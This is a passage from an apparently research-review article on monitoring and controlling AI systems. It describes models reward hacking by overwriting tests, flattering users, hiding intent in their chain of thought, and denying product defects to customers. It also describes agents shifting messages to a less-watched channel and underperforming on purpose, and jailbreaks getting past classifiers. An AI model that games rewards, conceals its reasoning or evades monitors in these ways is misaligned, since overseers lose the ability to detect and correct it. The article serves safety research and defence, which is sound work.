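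Wong and colleagues used the probe to separate changes in the text from changes in the activations. They ran the trained policy's answers through the original model and applied the probe to that model's activations. If the probe missed a hack there, the text alone was enough to evade it. They then compared this score with the probe's score on the trained policy's activations for the same text. The difference is the representation drift, which is negative if training has changed the activations in a way that lowers the score for the same text.

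In the probe runs, the policy first found hacks whose text the probe missed, and its activations drifted only after hacking had become common. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. No gradients passed through the probe, so a single penalty per answer was enough to cause the drift, contrary to an earlier study that Wong and colleagues cite. The drift was fairly local. It was strongest at layer 22 of the model's 36, where the probe read the activations, weaker at layer 18 and absent at layer 9. In later layers, the scores rose slightly.

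Wong and colleagues got much better results with a probe fitted on real examples of the hack, which they collected from three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the same data order and a penalty from the new probe, they found neither hacking nor drift. With seven new data orders, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted by −0.32, as much as with the first probe. Few developers could afford to let a large training run fail, collect its hacks and repeat the run in the same order.

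Drift can therefore develop in a model that behaves well. In one run with the loose threshold, the model never hacked, yet the deception probe flagged about 60% of its answers at first and almost none by the end. This made the probe look more accurate, but when Wong and colleagues tested it on stored examples of hacks, it caught only 48%, down from 89% before the run. Training against the false alarms had changed the policy's activations in a way that also hid real hacks.

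### How strongly to intervene

A developer has to decide whether to penalise flagged answers or drop them, and how large any penalty should be. An invented example shows how these choices affect training under GRPO. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to a problem it cannot solve. Twelve are honest failures, and four are hacks, of which the monitor catches three. The table gives each answer's reward relative to the group's average, in standard deviations. Positive values make an answer more likely, and the last column adds up the values for the four hacks.

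| Treatment | Honest failure | Caught hack | Missed hack | All four hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +6.9 |
| Screening | −0.29 | 0 | +3.46 | +3.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +3.87 | +3.1 |
| Penalty of 6 | +0.26 | −1.81 | +2.32 | −3.1 |

Screening and the standard penalty have almost the same effect here, and both still reinforce hacking overall. Only the double penalty discourages it overall. Under every treatment, the missed hack is reinforced more strongly than any other answer.

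To compare interventions, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Runs with a higher ratio had less hacking (r = −0.65) and more representation drift, though the correlation with drift was much weaker (r = 0.24). Half-strength penalties did not reduce hacking. Those policies hardly needed to evade the monitor, because they could accept the occasional penalty. The inequality predicts this failure because, at w = 0.5 and a 35% solve rate, the flagging rates would have to differ by 130 percentage points, which is impossible.

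The strongest setting, a progressive penalty at double weight, caused a different problem. This penalty grows with the probe's score and reduces the reward for nearly every answer, and here it almost cancelled the reward for correct code. In 40% of these runs, the model degenerated and stopped solving problems. The monitor wrongly flagged so many answers that a few useless ones it did not flag had the highest rewards in their groups. Training then reinforced these answers until the model wrote little else. In the runs that degenerated under a probe, the activations had drifted by −0.62 on average, compared with −0.24 under the standard probe penalty.

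Only 12 of the 670 runs degenerated. All 12 were on the coding task, and two of them involved a change to the task reward instead of a monitor. But similar failures occurred in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, where five of ten runs against a judge of mathematics answers collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Why screening can fail with perfect labels

Screening with the probe completely prevented representation drift. The policy isn't penalised when the monitor flags an answer, so training puts less pressure on it to lower the probe's score. But it could still find hacks whose text the probe missed, and screening brought no benefit when judges were used instead.

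Screening was not safe even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack from training, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. This happened because they count an answer as a hack only if it replaces the tests and does not also solve the problem, so a correct answer that replaces the tests stays in training with its full reward. The policy can therefore learn from these answers to replace the tests, and once it does so routinely, it will also do it when its solution is wrong. Penalising hacks instead of removing them would at least discourage replacing the tests when the solution is wrong. In this case, removing everything that resembles a hack works better than removing only answers that meet the definition, which is why the improved designs below use a low threshold.

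*Steering RL Training* found that penalties were generally better than screening at preventing hacking, and its probe penalty stopped hacking in all three runs. The later study ran more repeats for twice as many steps, but the difference in monitors may matter more. The earlier study trained its probe on solutions to similar coding problems, including examples of the actual hack, and its judge's instructions listed overwriting tests as an example. The later study's deception probe and generic judge had no such information about the hack. The successful penalties are therefore evidence about monitors built by developers who already know the flaw, and who could often fix the tests instead.

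Screening also has drawbacks. In one earlier run, the monitor discarded more than half of the answers, so the few hacks it missed made up a larger part of each update, and hacking rose sharply within a few steps. Penalising honest answers, however, discourages good coding. At the same monitor accuracy, the screened models scored about 2.3 points higher on the coding test than the penalised models.

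### Thresholds, judges and easier problems

The probe's loose threshold suppressed hacking better than its standard one, despite being less accurate (70% versus 76%), because it caught 88% of hacks instead of 51%. A developer who chose the threshold with the best accuracy would therefore have picked the less effective standard setting. The strict threshold caught only 13% of hacks and did not help. *Steering RL Training* reports a similar result. During training, its judge was right only about half the time but still caught about 85% to 95% of hacks. A penalty based on the judge gave some protection, but the model learned noticeably less about coding.

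The table of monitors also shows that a threshold can transfer badly to other data. Wong and colleagues chose the probe's loose threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on the deception data, but it gave 40% on coding solutions.

More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though this result is tentative because there were only four judges. Tests before training did not predict which judges would lose less. GLM 5.1 was slightly less accurate than Qwen3 235B beforehand, but its accuracy fell less. Models trained against GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's, because GLM seemed to accept comments justifying the hack more readily.

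Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. The model could initially solve 20% of the standard set, and every unmonitored run on that set ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it could initially solve 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs hardly changed the share that ended in hacking, so the easier problems did more than delay it.

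GRPO's scoring probably explains this. A lone hack among 15 failures scores almost four standard deviations above the group's average. If eight of the other answers solve the problem honestly, the hack scores only 0.88 above, and the honest solutions get the same score. A higher solve rate also lowers the standard that a monitor must meet. At 49%, the inequality requires a difference of 51 points instead of 65. Partial credit for passing some of the tests, which also gives honest attempts more reward, had no clear effect.

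Developers can avoid problems that are far beyond a model's ability, where hacking is the only way to get the full reward. They cannot always choose easy problems, though, because a model learns little from those it already solves.

### The improved designs on the other tasks

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons for the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, screened with the probes and switched to a more capable judge.

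On the medical task, the simple probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved probe penalty cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of models trained without the flaw, and lowered medical accuracy by only 1.2 points. The improved judge cut sycophancy by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy. The probe's success is surprising because it was a poor classifier. With the lower threshold, it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others, so it discarded almost half of the good answers during training. Those errors did little harm here, perhaps because an honest correct answer already received twice the reward for agreeing with a mistake.

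On the biography task, the improved judge worked well but the improved probe barely worked. The table shows each model's average scores, between 0 and 1, for the number of claims and the share a checker could confirm from a Wikipedia extract.

| Model | Number of claims | Share of claims confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Trained without the flaw | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Unmonitored | 0.96 | 0.11 |
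| Simple judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Simple probe penalty | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86.2 points, but the model still made fewer accurate claims than one trained without the flaw. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Screening and the easier problems slightly increased hacking.

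Before training, this probe had caught 68% of invented biographies and wrongly flagged 32% of the others. It caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, it was flagging hacks no more often than honest answers, and neither a penalty nor screening could have given the policy a useful training signal. Adjusting the weight or the threshold would not have made up for the probe's failure to detect the behaviour.

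Even the successful designs relied on knowledge a developer might not have. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds for these tasks using labelled examples from those same tasks, including hacks by unmonitored models. All their results come from one small model, and they found no intervention that eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

### A judge in a large training run

Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes a similar judge in the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. In the software engineering tasks, Beam submits changes to a code repository, and hidden tests check them. If a submission passes, the judge examines the code and the tests for signs of reward hacking. A submission that the judge classifies as a successful hack receives no reward.

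This resembles the standard penalty in the coding experiments, because a caught hack probably earns the same reward as an honest failure. A hack would then still be worth trying on any task that Beam could not solve. But Reflection also uses safeguards other than the judge. The tests run in a separate environment, so Beam cannot tamper with them while it works, and the developers delete repository history that might contain the solution. They also discard command-line tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails to solve. Before training, they have another agent try to cheat on the command-line tasks and remove any where it succeeds.

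These measures reduce the number of hacks that the judge has to catch. Reflection does not state how often the judge flagged a submission, how many hacks it missed, or whether its accuracy changed over the full reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million attempts. The Beam report is therefore evidence that developers use such judges at scale, but not that the judges stay accurate.

### Moving to where nobody is watching

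All these monitors examined every answer. If a monitor covers only part of what a system does, the system can also learn to avoid the penalty by using the unmonitored part, even if the monitor makes no mistakes. Liu and Xia (2026) studied this in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, using two small learning agents. One agent knows which of four targets is correct and sends a symbol to the other, which has to name the target. The sender can use a public route, which delivers 98% of messages, or a second route, which delivers 84%. Only the second route deducts points, 0.08 per use. A correct answer earns both agents 1 point.

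The agents developed a code in 39 of 40 runs without being taught one. Liu and Xia then introduced a monitor that learned to interpret the messages and deducted 0.8 points from the agents whenever it confidently identified the target. The monitor checked up to 95% of messages on the public route and up to 15% on the other route.

| Monitoring | Share of messages on the second route | Correct answers |
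|---|---|---|
| None | 14%, 14% | 99%, 97% |
| Partial | 84%, 71% | 91%, 91% |
| Both routes equally | 27%, 26% | 98%, 99% |

Each cell gives results from two separate sets of 20 runs. Under partial monitoring, most of the traffic moved to the second route, and the agents still found the target about nine times in ten. Accuracy fell sharply when Liu and Xia shuffled the messages, which confirms that the agents were still communicating.

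The difference in charges explains the move to the second route. If the monitor reads about 90% of the messages it checks, charges are up to 0.68 points per message on the public route and about 0.11 on the second. The saving of 0.57 points easily exceeds the combined loss from the 0.08-point fee and the extra lost messages, which take away at most another 0.14.

The monitor still identified the target in about 90% of the messages it checked, so a test of its accuracy would have looked reassuring. But the agents had moved to the route where it checked less often. They did not learn to disguise their messages, as none of the 40 runs met Liu and Xia's criteria for this.

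Checking both routes equally removed most of the incentive to switch routes but did not stop the communication, because the messages still earned more points than the penalties took away. To discourage it, Liu and Xia let the sender stay silent and deducted 1.10 points for every message on either route. The sender then sent messages in 5% of rounds, down from 73%. It went silent in 18 of 20 runs, but in the other two it still sent a message about half the time. Penalising correct answers instead made the agents answer wrongly on purpose, and their accuracy fell below chance.

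These agents are far simpler than language models, and Liu and Xia had built the second route into the game, so the experiment does not show that an AI agent would discover an unmonitored route by itself. It does show that when a developer penalises what a monitor flags in one channel, such as an agent's messages to other agents, a fall in flags has at least two possible explanations, even if the monitor is accurate. To find out which explanation is right, the developer has to measure activity in the other channels too and check whether the agents still depend on the information they exchange.

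## Training when the classifier reads the model's written reasoning

A classifier that reads a model's chain of thought may detect a plan before the model carries it out, and can sometimes distinguish a deliberate cheat from an honest mistake. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict how the model will behave, even if it isn't a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

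Training on this kind of judge carries a special risk, because the reasoning can change while the answer stays the same. In the notation used earlier for a penalty, the reward for reasoning c followed by answer o is

r(o) − λ·s(c)

where r is again the task reward, and the judge's score s now depends only on the reasoning. If the policy can write the same answer after more innocent reasoning, it keeps all of r(o) and avoids the penalty. A judge that reads only the answer does not allow this, since the policy has to change at least the answer to lower its score.

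The policy can do this more easily when the answer depends less on the written reasoning. A model that has to work through a hard problem in writing would lose reward if it left out the steps, but a simple cheat, such as redefining a test function, needs almost no written reasoning. In the post on Anthropic's training errors, Redwood Research similarly expects training against the chain of thought to mainly affect what a model writes down when it doesn't need to, with less effect on its ability to do difficult reasoning without writing it down.

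### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the task

Several papers since 2025 report that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide its intent while it keeps misbehaving. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell when developers can safely optimise the chain of thought. They distinguish rewards on reasoning that align with the reward on the output, are independent of it, or conflict with it.

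For the coding model, a reward for working through the test inputs by hand is aligned with the task reward, because the habit also helps the model write correct code. A reward for reasoning in English is roughly independent of the task reward, since the model can solve or fail the problem in any language. A penalty for reasoning about how to disable the tests conflicts with the task reward if disabling them earns full marks. Yan and Hewitt (2026) note in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Kaufmann and colleagues found that reasoning can become obfuscated when the two rewards conflict.

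GRPO makes the conflict especially direct because it compares answers within a group. Two answers might use the same code to disable the tests, while only one mentions the plan in its reasoning. With the 3-point penalty used earlier, the answer that mentions the plan earns 0.5 points and the other earns 3.5. The update therefore favours leaving the plan out of the reasoning and still rewards disabling the tests.

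Whether a penalty conflicts with the task depends on which behaviour the task reward reinforces. If the policy can't tamper with the tests, reasoning about tampering doesn't increase its task reward, so penalising that reasoning doesn't reduce the reward either. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole could therefore mistake a conflicting penalty for an independent one.

Developers can also reward reasoning that makes the judge more accurate. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) tried this, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the gains as limited and inconsistent. It suggests that a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

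### Pressure from training that scores only the output

The obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. This prevents the reward from depending on the reasoning directly, but training still changes the reasoning. In the method that Yan and Hewitt use, which resembles GRPO, the update for one sampled response is

A(o)·[Σ ∇log π(reasoning tokens) + Σ ∇log π(answer tokens)]

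Here A(o) is the answer's reward minus the group's average, and each sum runs over the tokens in that part of the response. A(o) depends only on the answer, but it multiplies both sums, so training makes the reasoning before a high-scoring answer more likely even if the grader never saw that reasoning. If innocent-sounding reasoning tends to lead to answers that pass a safety judge, training will reinforce it.

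The model also uses the same weights to produce its reasoning and its answers, so a habit learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues) identifies this as a source of obfuscation. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that obfuscation learned this way can carry over to tasks the model never trained on, so the damage may not be limited to tasks where a safety judge scored the answers.

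One possible remedy is to apply the task reward to the whole response but the safety penalty only to the answer's tokens, so that the penalty no longer directly reinforces particular reasoning. The penalty could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. A developer could address this by using a separate model for each, but would then have to train and run two models.

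Some models learn to hide their reasoning without being rewarded for it. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment that trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on synthetic documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its reasoning and the threat of a shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. They contained no examples of hidden reasoning. When a product had a defect, the trained model denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of these denials.

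### Reasoning that never mentions the reward

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a flawed task reward is enough to make reasoning uninformative, with no safety classifier in training. They trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks. For each task, they trained one version of the model on a correct reward and another on a reward that favoured something other than what the developer intended. A monitor then read the task and the model's reasoning, but not its answer, and decided whether the model was pursuing the intended goal.

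The table includes a monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). The score multiplies a measure of how many cheats the monitor catches by a measure of how often it doesn't flag other responses, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Task | Intended behaviour | What the flawed reward favoured | Responses that cheat after training | Monitorability score |
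|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Give equal scores to two answers that people liked equally | Preferring the answer from a Gemini model | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Pass all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating responses. In the length task, answers could run to three times the limit even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". A much stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.09 and did not help on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

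Nothing in this training rewarded concealment. Yan and Hewitt propose that the models mostly reason about what the prompt asks for, while training changes their answers to suit the reward. To test whether the contradiction between the prompt and the reward was responsible, they removed the word limit from the prompt. The average score barely changed, at 0.19 compared with 0.21, although one of the three models became easier to monitor.

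In another test, researchers gave the trained models' reasoning to the original model and had it write the answer. On the length task, the original model exceeded the limit about as often when the reasoning listed many topics to cover as when the reasoning openly stated the goal of exceeding the limit. So reasoning can help produce a cheat without revealing it to a monitor.

The scores stayed low throughout training rather than falling from a high level, although the paper's title refers to degradation. The monitor could not see the answer. On the length task, a program that counts words would have caught every cheat. The experiment therefore tests how much the reasoning reveals by itself, and how dangerous it is to treat clean reasoning as evidence of a clean answer.

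### Restoring informative reasoning

Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy that does not require the developer to know the flaw in advance. After an ordinary training run, a language model reads high- and low-reward responses from different stages of the run and writes eight candidate descriptions of what earns a high reward. The developer keeps the description that most increases the original model's reward when added to the prompt. For the judging task, one description read, "The reward function favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality."

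The developer then trains the original model again, adding the description to the prompt for half of the responses in each group. The update treats those responses as if the model had written them without the description, so it learns to mention the reward unprompted. The share of cheating responses that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%, and the average monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The models still cheated in 79% of responses, down from 87%. On the judging task, the method also caused more false alarms on models trained with the correct reward.

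The description may be more useful than the second run, because a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini can fix the reward. The developer then no longer needs a model that explains its bias while acting on it.

Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning directly for being informative about the answer. For each prompt x, the policy writes n pairs of reasoning z and answer o, and the reward for pair i is

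r(i) = (1/|o(i)|)·[log π(o(i)|x, z(i)) − log((1/n)·Σ π(o(i)|x, z(k)))]

The sum runs over all n pieces of reasoning, and |o(i)| is the length of the answer in tokens. The formula compares the answer's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from every attempt. Suppose there are four attempts, and an answer has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.01 after each of the other three. The average is 0.1075, and the term in brackets is log(0.4/0.1075), or about 1.3. If all four pieces of reasoning are just "Output code", the term is zero.

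Capping the reward at the 75th percentile of each group concentrates training on the least informative reasoning. A separate constraint limits how much the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change. Without it, the policy could earn the reward by inventing a code in which harmless phrases stand for particular answers. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the policy no specific monitor to evade.

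In one test, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. A cheat here is a program that passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones. The last column is the average cheating rate multiplied by the share of cheats that the monitor missed.

| Policy | Cheats | Correct programs | Cheats flagged | Other answers flagged | Unflagged cheats, share of all answers |
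|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85% |
| Informativeness reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5% |
| Reward with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17% |

The version without the constraint had the fewest unflagged cheats, but more than two thirds of its answers were neither cheats nor correct programs. With the constraint, the policy solved almost half of the problems. Most of this improvement came from a switch to different reasoning, after which the original policy would also have written correct code. So the training mainly replaced the cheating and did less to reveal it. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

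The results were better for the model that had learned concealment from documents. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the rest. Anwar and colleagues also used the method on models that had not been deliberately given a fault. On three safety benchmarks, it made both judges and probes better at predicting whether the model's answer would be unsafe.

These are all deliberately constructed cases, and the researchers do not know whether the method would repair faults that arise naturally in stronger models. They also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. A developer who adopts the method also starts optimising the reasoning directly, even without a monitor.

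Another proposal, called confessions, does not score the reasoning. After the model has answered, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and this reward does not affect the answer's score, so the model loses no reward by admitting a cheat. The design removes the conflict between the two rewards, but it depends on a judge that can recognise a false report, because a denial earns as much as an honest report if the judge also misses the cheat.

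### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. But in May 2026 it disclosed that some of the automated graders it used in reinforcement learning had been able to read those chains of thought. It discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such exposure and scanned earlier training runs. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake.

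Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking among the affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its findings and added information in response to Redwood's criticism.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not that of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments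 exposed more samples than any released model's training did.

Redwood mostly agreed with this analysis, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader had penalized it only in those, the penalty would have applied to about one in 67,000 of all trajectories. (The review gives a share ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could then have learned to stop mentioning such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same.

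The comparison of graders could easily have missed this. Redwood notes that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither can see the reasoning, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing it. A weak effect can also add up because frontier training runs are so large. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is only Redwood's guess, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would still amount to 1.5 billion tokens.

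The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or similar warning signs at perhaps 3%. If it had, a monitor would probably still notice a harmful action in progress, because the model would reason about the action while taking it. But developers would have lost evidence about what the model was inclined to do, and models trained partly on its outputs might inherit the problem. The reviewer also wrote that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

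Anthropic exposed reasoning in a larger share of its training. Redwood, citing Anthropic's risk reports and system cards, says a technical error gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed reasoning when training Opus 4, apparently because it had not made clear whether staff should avoid doing so.

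Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the largest error. If the exposed episodes were spread evenly, 100 samples would include at least one of them with the following probability.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|
| 8% | More than 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 78% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

For rarer errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a stored trajectory and checks whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the 8% error in a few hours and set up a fairly reliable check in a couple of person-weeks.

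Better checks would not address the indirect pressure that training on outputs alone puts on a model's reasoning. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading of reasoning is not the main cause. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, so training on the output affects both. The review of OpenAI's disclosure also warns against focusing on accidental grading, since this kind of spillover may matter more.

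### Controllability and GPT-6 Astra

A model can also make a monitor less useful by deliberately changing its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tests whether models can do this. It uses more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a word relevant to the problem. A model's controllability score is the share of cases in which it follows the instruction.

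Frontier models of the time scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder reports that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1%, and that models scored 37.8% to 69.3% when they had to control their final output instead. Models often noticed that they had broken the instruction and then broke it again. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores only slightly. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered scores, and one open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

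The test measures whether a model can follow a user's instructions about the form of its reasoning. OpenAI uses this as a stand-in for the ability to hide a harmful plan, which is harder to measure. The two abilities could differ in either direction. For example, a model that can't avoid capital letters might still be able to leave out one incriminating sentence. The pressures described above can also affect a model with a low score, because they change what it tends to write without requiring deliberate control. OpenAI said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

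In September 2026, Forkast reported that the score for control over reasoning had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. That is about as much control as the March models had over their final outputs. Monitorability fell at the same time. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

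Forkast links the loss of legibility to Astra's architecture, which uses recurrent depth and leaves less readable traces of the model's computation. If that is the main cause, keeping the reasoning away from graders could not have prevented the loss. But the published figures do not separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and believes the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Such tasks could still include simple cheats, such as disabling a test. OpenAI also reports that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than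 GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment evaluations. However, the fall in monitorability also weakens those evaluations to the extent that they rely on the model's reasoning.

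## Using a classifier to steer a system while it runs

A developer who will not train on a classifier can still use its score to control the system at run time. The model's weights stay fixed, so the model cannot learn to evade the classifier. But the system can select unsafe answers that the classifier fails to flag, because selection needs only a set of candidates and a rule for choosing among them. Suppose a fixed model writes 20 answers to a prompt, 18 of them unsafe, and the classifier flags 17 of the unsafe answers and neither of the safe ones. If the system delivers one of the three unflagged answers at random, it has a one-in-three chance of delivering the unsafe one.

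### Blocking

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect and block weapons misuse. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt. Another rescores the answer at every token, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

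The connection between classifier and model can fail even when the classifier works. During an earlier test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a month's trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

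Paid attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on this system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. With so few successes, the size of the improvement is uncertain. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Blocking on a probe's score does not change the model, so it cannot cause the representation drift that Wong and colleagues found in training. But attackers adapt to the blocking by rewording refused requests, trying again and keeping whatever works, so they end up with requests that the classifier gets wrong.

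### Blocking compared with resampling

When a classifier flags an answer, a system can draw another instead of refusing, but this can make it more likely to deliver a violation. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and that 90% of the model's answers to one prompt are violations. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are violations, of which 45 pass, and 100 are good, of which 99 pass. A system that refuses when an answer is flagged delivers a violation 4.5% of the time and a good answer 9.9% of the time. A system that resamples until an answer passes always delivers one, and it is a violation about 31% of the time (45 of the 144 that pass).

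With q for the share of samples that violate, t for the classifier's true positive rate and f for its false positive rate, the chance of delivering a violation is

blocking: q(1 − t)

resampling: q(1 − t) / [q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

| Samples that violate | Violation delivered, blocking | Violation delivered, resampling | Nothing delivered, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1.9% |
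| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 85.6% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 83% | 94.1% |

The share of delivered answers that violate policy is the same under both methods. Resampling does more harm only because it delivers an answer in cases where the other method would refuse. Ordinary prompts lead to few refusals, so a developer who compared the two methods on ordinary traffic would see almost no difference.

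Limiting the number of attempts reduces how often the system delivers a violation. On the prompt where 90% of samples violate, a system that gives up after two attempts delivers a violation 8% of the time, and one that gives up after ten does so 25% of the time. Several flags in a row also suggest that the prompt is the problem, which is a good reason to refuse. An agent that retries after a block is resampling, even if the developers didn't intend it.

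The 31% figure depends on the classifier's misses varying from one sample to the next, for example with the wording. If the classifier instead missed every violation on 5% of such prompts and none on the rest, resampling would deliver a violation about 4.5% of the time. That is the same rate as blocking, because further samples would not give the classifier new chances to miss a violation. Real classifiers probably fall between these two cases.

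### Choosing among samples

Resampling accepts the first answer that passes the classifier, while best-of-n sampling generates n answers and takes the one with the highest score. Many systems discard the flagged answers and then deliver the remaining one that a reward model scores highest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the delivered answer passes the learned filter but breaks the rule the filter is meant to enforce.

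They prove that a very small error in the filter can be enough for the system to deliver unsafe answers. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score higher with the reward model than any safe answer. The system then delivers an unsafe answer whenever its N samples include at least one of these, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The outcome depends on which answers get the highest rewards, which the filter's average accuracy doesn't measure. If the highest-scoring answers were safe, drawing more samples would reduce the risk.

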